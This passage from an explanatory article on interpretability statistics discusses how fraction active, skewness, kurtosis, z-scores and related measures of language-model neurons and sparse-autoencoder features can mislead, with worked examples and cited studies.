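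The extreme values in the hidden state start in feed-forward neurons. *House of Cards* (2024) traces them to the intermediate values of an early feed-forward layer, which are the activations of its neurons. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the source to a few neurons in each of six models of up to 32 billion parameters. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one number in the layer's input was 8.8 on the first token of a random sequence and at most about 1 on the others. Both branches of a gated neuron grow roughly in proportion to such a number, so their product grows roughly with its square. The output weights of a single neuron, out of 8,192 in the layer, account for nearly all of the resulting spike, which reaches about 400 in the hidden state. In the other five models, two or three neurons produce the spike together. These neurons must therefore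 have enormous activations on first tokens, so their means and standard deviations mostly reflect those tokens.

Large neuron spikes seem to occur mainly in gated models. *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (2024) found them in early and late layers of such models, where one token's spike set the scale for all the others, but found more modest values in ungated models. In the hidden state, large values appear with or without gating. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, the largest hidden-state value was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with ungated GELU. Adding a normalisation step after each block cut it to 520, and another normalisation design cut it to 92, without making the models worse at predicting text. Newer models may therefore have much smaller spikes, so it is worth checking each model.

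Analysts often leave out the first token because its activations reflect its position and almost nothing about the text. Gurnee and colleagues, for instance, excluded padding, newlines and the special token that begins each sequence when they computed correlations between neurons. Removing only that special token is not always enough, because an ordinary word in first position, or an early full stop or newline, can also produce a spike in activation.

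Excluding the beginning-of-sequence marker can also mislead. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to it, and these could look dead if it were left out. They also suggest that attention heads, which move information between tokens, may switch off by attending to the marker. In GPT2-medium, the median head's output from the marker was 19.4 times smaller than its average output from other tokens. Keeping separate totals for first tokens and for the rest avoids having to choose whether to include the marker. Trimming the highest 1% of activations is worse, because it would remove all of neuron A's activity.

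### Skewness and kurtosis

Two further statistics describe what the mean and standard deviation leave out. If zᵢ is the z-score of the activation aᵢ,

skewness = (1/N) Σ zᵢ³ and kurtosis = (1/N) Σ zᵢ⁴.

Skewness is positive when the large departures from the mean are mostly upwards, negative when they are mostly downwards, and zero for a symmetric distribution. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie very far from the mean on either side. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, though some software subtracts the 3 and reports "excess" kurtosis. Multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive constant changes neither statistic, so, unlike raw means, both can be compared between neurons whose activations are on different scales.

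The three neurons with a mean of 0.2 now look quite different, as does neuron D, which matches B except for one activation of 50.

| Neuron | Fraction active | Mean when active | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 | 1.99 | 9.8 | 98 |
| B | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.1 | 2.0005 | 0.20005 | 0.602 | 3.2 | 55 |

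Among F, B and G, the neurons that are active less often have higher skewness and kurtosis. But D's kurtosis is nearly seven times B's because of a single token in a million, so a high value can mean either a selective neuron or one odd token. A neuron that responded only to the first token of each 512-token excerpt, always with the same strength, would also have a high kurtosis, about 510.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

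Gurnee and colleagues used these measures in a search for "universal" neurons, which reappear when the same kind of model is retrained from a different random starting point. They compared activations over 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most correlated neuron in each of four retrained models. They averaged these four correlations and subtracted a baseline, the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. A neuron counted as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 neurons passed, a little over 1%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT2-small.

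They then compared the universal neurons with others in the same layer. They calculated the mean, skewness and kurtosis of each neuron's pre-activation, the value w·x + b before the nonlinear function. Universal neurons tended to have large negative biases and clearly negative pre-activation means, so they were active on fewer tokens. Their skewness and kurtosis were very high. Their pre-activations were usually below zero and occasionally far above it, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. Many did have clear interpretations, such as a particular word, a letter of the alphabet or a comma in the previous token. The other neurons usually had a skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a normal distribution.

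These are pre-activations, which matters because ReLU creates skewness by setting negative values to zero. If a neuron's pre-activation follows a normal distribution centred on zero, it has no skewness, but its activation after ReLU has a skewness of about 1.6. Skewness measured after the nonlinear function is therefore weak evidence of anything special about the neuron.

The link between universality and kurtosis may also be partly due to the method. Correlation weights extreme values heavily, so two neurons that share a few very strong responses can correlate well even if they have little else in common. That would favour neurons with high kurtosis. Still, the clear interpretations suggest that much of the pattern is real.

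### Activation ranges for concepts

Haider and colleagues report that a neuron's activations on each concept very nearly follow a normal distribution, which can be described by just its mean and standard deviation. Their "neurons" are positions in the hidden state, mostly in the next-to-last layer. Each text supplies one value per neuron, taken at the text's last token or, in BERT, at its summary token. The concepts are the class labels of five datasets, such as news topics, emotions and film-review sentiment. For every neuron and class, they collected the values and measured how far these departed from a normal distribution.

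In Llama-3.2-3B, average skewness was within 0.01 of zero on all five datasets, and average kurtosis ranged from 3.2 to 4.0. Between 91% and nearly 100% of neurons counted as practically normal, meaning that their Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the observed and the normal cumulative distributions, was at most 0.1.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Positive and negative skewness cancel in an average, as activations do, so many neurons could be lopsided even if the average skewness is near zero. A neuron can also have rare extreme values and stay within the 0.1 tolerance. If 99% of a neuron's values followed a normal distribution and the other 1% followed the same curve shifted up by 5 standard deviations, the gap would be only about 0.03, though the kurtosis would be about 6.7. The bulk of each distribution is probably close to a bell curve, but the tails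 may not be.

This doesn't conflict with the skewed neurons in GPT-2, because the two studies measured different things. Haider and colleagues looked at hidden-state positions, using one token per text and analyzing each class separately, while Gurnee and colleagues looked at feed-forward neurons over all kinds of tokens.

The abstract of *Neurons Speak in Ranges* describes the overlap between classes as minimal, but the paper's measurements vary widely. For BERT on encyclopaedia categories, 86% of the pairwise comparisons between classes showed less than 25% overlap. For Llama on emotions, only 4% showed less than 25% overlap, and 42% showed more than 75%. Llama's true overlap may be higher still, since Haider and colleagues kept only texts that it had classified correctly. BERT's classes may have overlapped less because BERT, unlike Llama, had been fine-tuned for classification.

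Haider and colleagues found something similar when they intervened on neurons. They gave each class a range, within 2.5 standard deviations of a neuron's mean activation for that class, and set the neuron to zero only when its activation fell inside the target class's range. On news topics, this cut Llama's accuracy on the target topic from 100% to about 7%, and on the other topics to about 52%. When they set the same neurons to zero on every text, accuracy on the other topics fell to 34%. The ranges therefore carry some information about the topic, but many activations from other topics also fall inside them.

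## What does the fraction active tell you?

The fraction active doesn't measure how strongly a neuron activates, so an enormous spike on a first token counts no more than any other activation. But it depends on what counts as active, which is harder to decide for recent models than for older ones.

### Choosing a threshold

Zero is a natural threshold for a ReLU neuron because the neuron adds nothing to the layer's output when its activation is zero. Most sparse autoencoder features are also exactly zero when inactive. Some autoencoders use ReLU, JumpReLU autoencoders set any value below a learned threshold to zero, and TopK autoencoders keep only the k strongest features on each token. With TopK, the average fraction active is known in advance. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained a TopK autoencoder with 6,144 features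 and k = 8, so its average feature is active on 8/6,144 of tokens, or 0.13%.

GELU neurons almost never output exactly zero. As the pre-activation falls below zero, the output drops to a minimum of −0.17 at a pre-activation of about −0.75, then rises back towards zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a GELU neuron whose pre-activation averages −2.0. The pre-activation rises above 3.5 on some speech verbs, such as "announced", and its lowest values, around −7, are mostly on "is" and "are". GELU turns −2 into about −0.05 and −7 into almost zero. Counting positive outputs would find the speech verbs but would not show that the neuron also reacts strongly to "is".

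The fraction active can depend heavily on the threshold. Suppose GELU neuron J outputs −0.15, −0.1, −0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.3, 1.5 and 6 on ten tokens, while neuron K outputs 2 on five of them and −0.1 on the other five. With a threshold of 0, J is active on 70% of the tokens and K on 50%. With a threshold of 1, J is active on 20% and K is still active on 50%.

| Threshold | Fraction active, J | Fraction active, K |
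|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 10% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 more than halves J's fraction active and reverses the order of the two neurons. Most of J's positive values are too small to affect the output much, so calling J 70% active is misleading.

An alternative to choosing a threshold for each neuron is to compare neurons with each other. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that processes images and text, records how often a neuron is in the top 1% of its layer. Each layer has 18,944 neurons, so about 189 qualify each time, and the average across neurons is always 1%. This method avoids per-neuron thresholds but has the same scale problem as raw maxima.

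The word "activated" can also describe a neuron's effect on the model's output. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) calls a neuron activated if removing it changes the model's output embedding by more than a set amount. Percentages based on this definition are not comparable with a count of positive activations.

### Signs in gated neurons

The gate value and input value of a gated neuron can each be negative, which gives the four combinations that GLUScope lists separately.

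| Gate value | Input value | Activation | Possible size |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | no fixed limit |
| positive | negative | negative | no fixed limit |
| negative | positive | negative | at most 0.28 × the input value |
| negative | negative | positive | at most 0.28 × the input value's size |

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) and *Soft Reasoning* (2025) both count a gated neuron as active when its gate branch is above zero. Another rule is to count it as active when the product of gate and input is positive. The two rules give very different results for the "again" neuron that Gerstner and Schütze examined. Its gate is positive and its input negative on 67.7% of tokens, and both are negative on 17.34%, which leaves about 15% for the other two combinations. The neuron is therefore active on between 67.7% and 82.7%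 of tokens by the gate rule, but on between 17.3% and 32.3% by the product rule. The gate rule also counts the neuron as inactive in exactly the cases where its activity was related to "again".

Negative gate values can matter a great deal. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, replaced negative gate values with zero in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, but only in the neurons whose gate values departed most from a normal distribution. Since Swish(0) = 0, this removes all the activity in those neurons that counts as inactive under the gate rule, and nothing else. Treating 2% of neurons this way doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, meaning they became much worse at predicting text. Treating just 1% sharply reduced their accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

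Random sets of the same size did far less damage. Kong and colleagues had to treat about 35% of Llama's neurons, choosing those closest to a normal distribution, to match the effect of the 1% on perplexity. Even then, grammar remained largely intact. So the gate rule probably misses little for most neurons, but for a few it misses activity that the model depends on.

### Share of tokens and share of texts

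Kerrigan and colleagues define a feature's activation rate as the share of texts in which it is active on at least one token. This is the fraction active after pooling by maximum, which can be far higher than the share of tokens, as neuron A showed. If a feature is active on a fraction f of tokens, independently of one another, the share of texts of L tokens that activate it is

1 − (1 − f)ᴸ.

For f = 0.13%, the formula gives a 6% chance that a 50-token text contains at least one active token, and a 73% chance for a 1,000-token text. The true share of texts is usually lower because real activations tend to cluster. For example, a text about football mentions football many times.

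### Dead neurons in OPT

The best-known counts of active neurons come from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023). They studied OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so they could record whether each activation was zero. To count dead neurons, they used over 20 million tokens of varied text, including Wikipedia, Reddit, court documents and code.

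In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were never active. These dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and in the layers that had the most of them, the remaining neurons were also active least often. Larger models had more dead neurons. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers detect shallow patterns such as particular words, and that these are few enough for many of them to have their own neurons in a large model. They suggest that later layers deal with far more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron has to cover several.

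The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons, apparently because of a small difference in design. It applies its normalisation step after each block, whereas the other OPT models apply it before.

### What "dead" can mean

A neuron that was never active on 20 million tokens might be unable to activate, or it might respond to something too rare to have appeared. Suppose its true fraction active is p and tokens are independent. The chance of seeing no activation in n tokens is

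(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ,

which falls to 5% when pn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n. For 20 million tokens this is 1.5 in 10 million, which still allows 150,000 activations in a trillion tokens. OPT's training data had about 180 billion tokens according to Voita and colleagues, so a neuron at the bound would have been active some 27,000 times during training.

The bound is looser if activations come in bursts. 20 million tokens make only 20,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each. If texts are the independent units, a neuron that was silent in all of them could still be active in up to 1.5 of every 10,000 texts. The bound also applies only to the kind of text sampled, so a neuron that detects Thai script can look dead on any amount of English.

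Only a neuron's weights can prove that it is dead. In a model that normalises x just before the layer, every x has the same length R, once the normalisation's learned scale and shift are folded into w and b. Since w·x is at most R‖w‖, a ReLU neuron with b < −R‖w‖ can never be active. A neuron with a higher bias may still be dead in practice, because the model may never produce an x in a direction that activates it.

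### Neurons that detect tokens or positions

Voita and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect particular tokens, using over 5 million tokens of text. They first selected neurons for which one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of activations. Among those tokens, they kept the ones that activated the neuron at least 95% of the times they appeared, then checked that the tokens they kept still accounted for 95% of the neuron's activations. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, including one that detects "school", "School", "schools" and a few other variants.

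This test is much stricter than requiring a low fraction active. A neuron active on 0.01% of tokens could detect every occurrence of a rare word, or it could respond to only one use of a common word. The second kind would fail the test because it would be inactive on most occurrences of the word. A true token detector's fraction active is almost the same as the combined frequency of its tokens, so it depends on the corpus as much as on the neuron.

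Some neurons hardly depend on the words at all. Voita and colleagues noticed neurons that were active only at the first few positions of a text, and then searched for others governed by position. Let f be a neuron's overall fraction active, and f_p its fraction active at position p in texts of T = 2,048 tokens. The mutual information between activity and position is

I = (1/T) Σ [ f_p ln(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) ln((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ],

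where the sum runs over all positions and a term that begins with zero counts as zero. If the neuron is equally active everywhere, f_p = f at every position and I is 0. If it is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second, f is 0.5, every position contributes ln 2, and I is 0.69.

Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if I, the mutual information between token position and whether the neuron is active, exceeded 0.05. With natural logarithms, a neuron active on 66% of tokens in one half of the text and 34% in the other would just pass, at 0.052. For a given fraction active, I is highest when position completely determines whether the neuron is active, and this maximum is low for rarely active neurons. A neuron active at the first 10 positions and nowhere else scores only 0.03, so the test misses it even though its activity depends only on position.

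In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off at regular position intervals, each shifted slightly from the next, so that together they cover every position. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more have no such oscillating neurons, and their positional neurons respond to broader ranges. Neuronpedia's prompts are 128 tokens long, so a neuron that switches on only after position 1,000 would look dead, and one that stays on until position 1,000 would look active all the time.

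### Current architectures

It is unclear how far the OPT counts apply to current models. Most of these have gated neurons, usually with SwiGLU according to *Prox* (2026). The activations of such neurons are almost never exactly zero, so hardly any would count as dead by the OPT definition. Counting nearly silent neurons would require a small threshold on the absolute activation, and the count would depend on the threshold chosen.

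Measurements suggest that gates are often open. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* required a neuron specific to a programming language to be active on more than 53.1% of that language's tokens in CodeLlama 7B, and more than 55.4% in Llama 3.1 8B. So even neurons chosen for being specific are very different from OPT's token detectors. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found that a neuron's gate tends to be positive more often when the neuron's output weights point away from its input weights, so how often a gate is open partly reflects what the neuron does with its input.

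### Reading a histogram of activation rates

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers often plot the activation rates of all the features in one histogram. The horizontal axis usually shows the logarithm of the rate, because rates can range from one in a million to one in two. On a linear axis, nearly all the features would fall into the first bar.

The rare end of the histogram depends heavily on the size of the dataset. With 3.1 million tokens, the lowest nonzero rate is one activation in 3.1 million, which has a base-10 logarithm of −6.49. The next possible values are −6.19 and −6.01, so the histogram has gaps there that are unrelated to the features. A feature with a true rate of one in a million would activate about three times on average, with a 4.5% chance of never activating. Features with no activations have no logarithm and need a separate bar, or they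 disappear from the plot.

In an autoencoder, dead features are mostly wasted capacity. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) periodically took features that had not activated for many training steps and reset their input weights to match data that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. Many dead features therefore suggest a training problem. A feature that activates only a few times is harder to judge, since it may be nearly dead or highly specific.

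A few dense features can account for most of the activity. Suppose 100 of 16,384 features are active on 30% of tokens and the rest on 0.1%. About 46 features are then active on an average token, and 30 of them (65%) are from the dense 100, which would be barely visible in the histogram. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, 2025) therefore recommends reporting an average interpretability score weighted by how often each feature is active, as well as the plain average.

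The fractions active also explain why training allows some features to be active on a large share of tokens, forming the dense end of the histogram. The usual penalty for JumpReLU autoencoders is the number of active features per token, whose average is the sum of the fractions active. Two features with rates of 0.2 and 0.0002 therefore incur the same penalty as two with rates of 0.1001 each. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each rate, the dense end largely vanished and the rest of the histogram barely changed, though reconstruction became slightly worse.

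### Are dense features artefacts?

Dense features, commonly defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens, are usually hard to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that interpretability scores fell as features became more frequent, at every level of sparsity they tried. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model of protein structure, where almost no feature in a high-frequency band had a clear meaning. An earlier comparison of stable and unstable features could not have shown a difference in interpretability, because matching the two groups on frequency had put both in that band.

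A feature that is hard to interpret is not necessarily an artefact. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined the densest features in several autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small. The two densest were always the same. One was active on about 40% of tokens and became more active later in the text, while the other was active on about 35% and was more active earlier. Other dense features came in pairs with nearly opposite output weights, and the less dense feature in each pair seemed to mean nothing. The paper conjectured that these pairs were a failure of training, with one feature cancelling spurious activity in the other.

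Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explain the pairs differently in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They found that most features active on more than 30% of tokens had a nearly exact opposite. A feature's activation cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is rarely close to zero, one of the two features will be active on almost every token, and both will be dense unless the quantity nearly always has the same sign.

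To test whether training an autoencoder creates dense features, they removed the directions spanned by the dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, the new autoencoder learned dense features again. This is good evidence that dense features come from something in the model's activations. It doesn't show that the model uses them, but further experiments showed that it uses some. For instance, removing one dense feature's direction markedly changed how uncertain the model was about the next token.

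Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified several types of dense feature, including features that track position, features that promote words with a given first letter, and features active on nouns, verbs and other content words. They explained less than half of the dense features this way, and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that retraining from a different random start recovers the same overall set of directions but not the same individual features. So looking for a meaning in each dense feature separately may be a mistake, even where the group as a whole carries real information. Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed dense features with a penalty, but this could just spread that information over many sparser features. They say they are unsure whether the penalty improved their autoencoders.

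### A rare neuron can have several meanings

A low fraction active does not show that a neuron responds to only one concept. Suppose neuron L outputs 2 on 50 tokens of web requests and 50 tokens of Korean, and 0 on the rest of a million tokens. It is active on 0.01% of tokens, the same as neuron A, and its maximum, mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis also match A's. Even if A responds to a single concept, no statistic computed from the activations alone can distinguish the two neurons.

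Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They also show why making neurons rarely active need not give each one a single meaning. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and still found neurons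 with several meanings.

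## What does a z-score tell you?

A z-score shows whether an activation is ordinary or extreme for a particular neuron. But researchers use the name for several different calculations, and even the simplest one depends heavily on how often the neuron is active.

### Different calculations with the same name

The simplest z-score, (a − μ)/σ, compares one activation with the same neuron's activations on a baseline. Neuron C's outputs, 10 and 12, have z-scores of −1 and 1, so neither looks unusual by this measure.

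Some researchers instead compare a neuron with the rest of its layer. They take a statistic such as the neuron's mean activation, subtract the average of that statistic over all neurons in the layer, and divide by its standard deviation across those neurons. If the mean activations in C's layer averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 1, C, whose mean is 11, would have a layer z-score of (11 − 1)/1 = 10.

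Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) report z-scores relative to the whole layer in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They ran eight language models on 50,000 text excerpts and studied positions in the final hidden state. They called a position an outlier dimension if its median activation was among the top 1% of absolute values across all positions in the layer and all excerpts. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand positions. The average z-score of these dimensions, measured against the layer's mean absolute activation, ranged from 8.8 in Qwen-14B to 29.1 in OPT-13B.

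These dimensions would look unremarkable against their own baselines because they are extreme on at least half of all inputs. A median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, so an outlier dimension's own z-score is between −1 and 1 at its median activation. A dimension with a high layer z-score may also have little influence on the model's predictions. When Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen, but only from 42.7% to 42.5% in OPT.

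A z-score can also be a test statistic, which measures how surprising a difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*. They trained an image network to classify scenes, proposed a label for each neuron in one layer, and tested the labels on new images from a web search. For the neuron they labelled "cross_walk", they compared its activations on 47 crosswalk images with its activations on 666 images found by searching for other labels. The mean activations were 4.17 and 0.67, the medians were 4.13 and 0, and the z-score was −8.92.

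This z-score comes from the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the activations. Dalal and colleagues chose it because they had no reason to expect a normal distribution. Pair every crosswalk image with every other image, and let U be the number of pairs in which the other image has the higher activation, with ties counted as half. If there are n₁ crosswalk images and n₂ others, then without a correction for ties

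z = (U − n₁n₂/2) / √[ n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/12 ].

If the label made no difference, U would average half of all pairs. By this formula, a z-score of −8.92 means the crosswalk image had the higher activation in about 89% of pairs. It doesn't mean that any image was 8.92 standard deviations from the neuron's mean. The sign depends only on which group the formula counts, so swapping the groups would give +8.92.

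The means and medians are easier to trust than some of the paper's percentages. Dalal and colleagues report that 91% of the crosswalk images reached an activation of at least 8.72. The mean would then be about 8, not 4.17, so the percentage probably includes every activation above zero.

### The standardised mean difference

A test statistic grows with the amount of data, so a large one can come from a small difference (the section on chance takes this up). The standardised mean difference, or Cohen's d, doesn't have this problem. It is

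d = (μ₁ − μ₂)/s,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are a neuron's means on two datasets and s is their pooled standard deviation, the square root of a weighted average of the two variances. If s is the standard deviation of the second dataset alone, d is simply the average z-score of the first dataset with the second as baseline.

*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) calculates d for 98,304 neurons, comparing original prose with AI-written prose, and ranks the neurons by |d|. It also calculates Welch's t, which divides the same difference in means by its standard error, √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations on the two datasets and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes.

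These quantities can differ greatly for the same neuron. Suppose we record neuron S on 10,000 tokens from contracts and 10,000 from recipes, and it outputs 2 on 100 of the contract tokens and 0 on every other token.

| Quantity | What it compares | Value for S |
|---|---|---|
| z-score when active | one activation with all 20,000 tokens | 14.1 |
| Standardised mean difference | the two means, in standard deviations | 0.14 |
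| Welch's t | the two means, in standard errors | 10.1 |

With a hundred times as much text of the same kind, t would rise to about 100 and the other two would stay the same. By convention, a d of 0.14 is very small, even though any token that activates S must come from a contract. It is small because S is inactive on 99% of contract tokens too, so knowing that a token comes from a contract does little to help predict S's activation.

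A large d doesn't require strong activity on the text of interest either. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of English-specific neurons whose mean activations on English text are within about 0.5 standard deviations of zero, but about 1.5 standard deviations from their means on other languages. Their means are therefore further from zero on other languages than on English, and a search for neurons strongly active on English would miss them.

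### Thresholds in single-cell recording

Neuroscientists judged responses against a neuron's own baseline long before anyone did so for language models. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, cite work from the early 1950s that found neurons firing selectively to particular stimuli. They call feature visualisation, the search for inputs that strongly activate a unit, "the single-unit electrophysiology of artificial neural networks".

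Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used a well-known criterion in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded from electrodes in eight epilepsy patients who looked at pictures of people, animals, objects and landmarks, six times each. They measured the response to a picture as the median number of spikes (electrical pulses) over the six viewings, counted from 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The baseline was the spike count in an equally long window before it appeared. To count, a response had to exceed the baseline mean by more than five standard deviations and contain at least two spikes. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture.

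One unit responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Its baseline averaged 0.02 spikes, and the five-standard-deviation threshold was 0.82 spikes, which implies a standard deviation of 0.16. A single spike was therefore about six standard deviations above the baseline, and without the two-spike minimum, it would have counted as a response. The unit's responses to the Aniston pictures averaged nearly five spikes, or 30 standard deviations above the baseline.

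Another recording site, which responded to the Sydney Opera House, had a baseline of 2.64 spikes. If its spike counts followed a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, the standard deviation would be 1.6, and a threshold five standard deviations above baseline would be nearly 11 spikes. A quiet unit needs only one spike to meet the same rule.

Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, write the criterion as a z-score above 5 and report what happened when they lowered it to 4. With the cut-off at 5, they found 134 responses to pictures and names of 47 people or other identities, while 101 stimuli for the same identities failed. Some of the 101 looked like good responses by eye, and 25 of them passed when the cut-off was 4. But using 4 for all the recordings would have added 12 identities whose responses looked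 very poor. Rey and colleagues therefore kept 5 for deciding which identities a unit responded to, and used 4 for deciding which pictures or names of those identities counted. They based this choice partly on visual inspection, since the definition of a z-score doesn't determine where the cut-off should be.

In these experiments the baseline was the time before each picture, so it mostly excluded the responses themselves. Interpretability researchers often score an activation against a dataset that contains it, which changes the z-score, as the next section explains.

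### Standardising removes scale but not shape

If every activation of a neuron is multiplied by a positive constant c, its mean and standard deviation are multiplied by c as well, so

(ca − cμ)/(cσ) = (a − μ)/σ.

An activation's z-score doesn't change if all of the neuron's activations are multiplied by a positive constant or have a constant added to them. So, unlike the raw maximum, it doesn't depend on the neuron's arbitrary scale.

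Standardising a neuron's activations doesn't change the shape of their distribution, so two neurons with the same mean and standard deviation can reach high z-scores at different rates. Skewness and kurtosis, which describe that shape, are averages of powers of z-scores, so they stay the same. A z-score of 5 would be very rare for most of the GPT2 neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied, but it could be far more common for the high-kurtosis neurons that recurred across training runs.

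### For an on/off neuron, the z-score measures rarity

The effect of shape is easiest to see in a neuron that outputs a fixed value h with probability p and zero otherwise. Its mean is hp. Its mean square is h²p, so its variance is h²p − h²p² = h²p(1 − p). When the neuron is active,

z = (h − hp) / (h√[p(1 − p)]) = √[(1 − p)/p].

The strength h has cancelled out, and only the probability of being active remains.

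| Probability of being active | z-score when active |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 |
| 0.0001 | about 100 |

This is why neuron A has a much higher z-score than neuron B, although both output 2 when active. If A output 0.002 instead of 2 when active, its z-score would still be 100. Ranking such neurons by z-score is the same as ranking them by fraction active, with the least often active first.

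When the strength of activation varies, the z-score depends on both how rarely the neuron is active and how strongly it activates. For a rarely active neuron, an activation of a has a z-score of approximately a/(r√f), where f is the fraction active and r is the root mean square of the neuron's nonzero activations. If the neuron were active a hundred times less often, with the same a and r, its z-scores would be ten times higher. Neuron E has a standard deviation of 0.315, so its outputs of 10 on legal text and 3 on French have z-scores of about 32 and 9. A cut-off of 5 would include both, but a list of its top-activating examples would not.

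A researcher may be looking for rarely active neurons. If many neurons are active on a text, those that are almost never active elsewhere are often the most informative about it. But the fraction active measures rarity directly, and a reader could easily mistake a z-score of 100 for a sign of an unusually strong response.

The same arithmetic probably explains much of the difference in z-scores between models in the outlier-dimension study. Suppose a few positions in a hidden state of 5,120 always had the same large value and the rest were always zero. Four such positions would have layer z-scores of √(5,116/4), or about 36, and 38 of them would have z-scores of about 12. Macocco and colleagues found averages of 29.1 for OPT's four outliers, 17.2 for Gemma's six, 11.9 for Llama's twelve and 8.8 for Qwen's 38. OPT's outliers may therefore have the highest z-scores mostly because there are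 so few of them.

### How rare is a z-score of 5?

For a normal distribution, the chance of a z-score of 5 or more is about 1 in 3.5 million. For other distributions, it can be as high as 1 in 26, by Cantelli's inequality. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022) give a short proof in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*.

Let Z be a neuron's z-score on a random baseline token, so that Z has mean 0 and variance 1, and let v be a positive number. Whenever Z is at least v, the quantity (1 + vZ)/(1 + v²) is at least 1, and so is its square. On other tokens the square is still at least 0. The probability that Z ≥ v therefore can't exceed the average of the square. The average of (1 + vZ)² is 1 + v², because Z averages 0 and Z² averages 1, which gives

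P(Z ≥ v) ≤ (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)² = 1/(1 + v²).

The two sides are equal only if the square is exactly 1 when Z ≥ v and exactly 0 otherwise, so Z must take just two values, v and −1/v. This is true of an on/off neuron, whose z-score is √[(1 − p)/p] when it is active and −√[p/(1 − p)] when it isn't. A real neuron that detects something rare and responds with nearly constant strength is therefore very close to the worst case.

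For distributions with a single peak, Ion and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, which is 4/9 of Cantelli's bound at this z-score. The table compares both bounds with some examples. "Exponential" means that strengths follow an exponential distribution when the neuron is active.

| Distribution of activations | Share of tokens with z ≥ 5 | Expected number in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.00003% | 0.3 |
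| Exponential, active on every token | 0.25% | 2,500 |
| Exponential, active on 10% of tokens | 1.0% | 10,200 |
| Upper bound with a single peak | 1.7% | 17,100 |
| Upper bound for any distribution | 3.8% | 38,500 |

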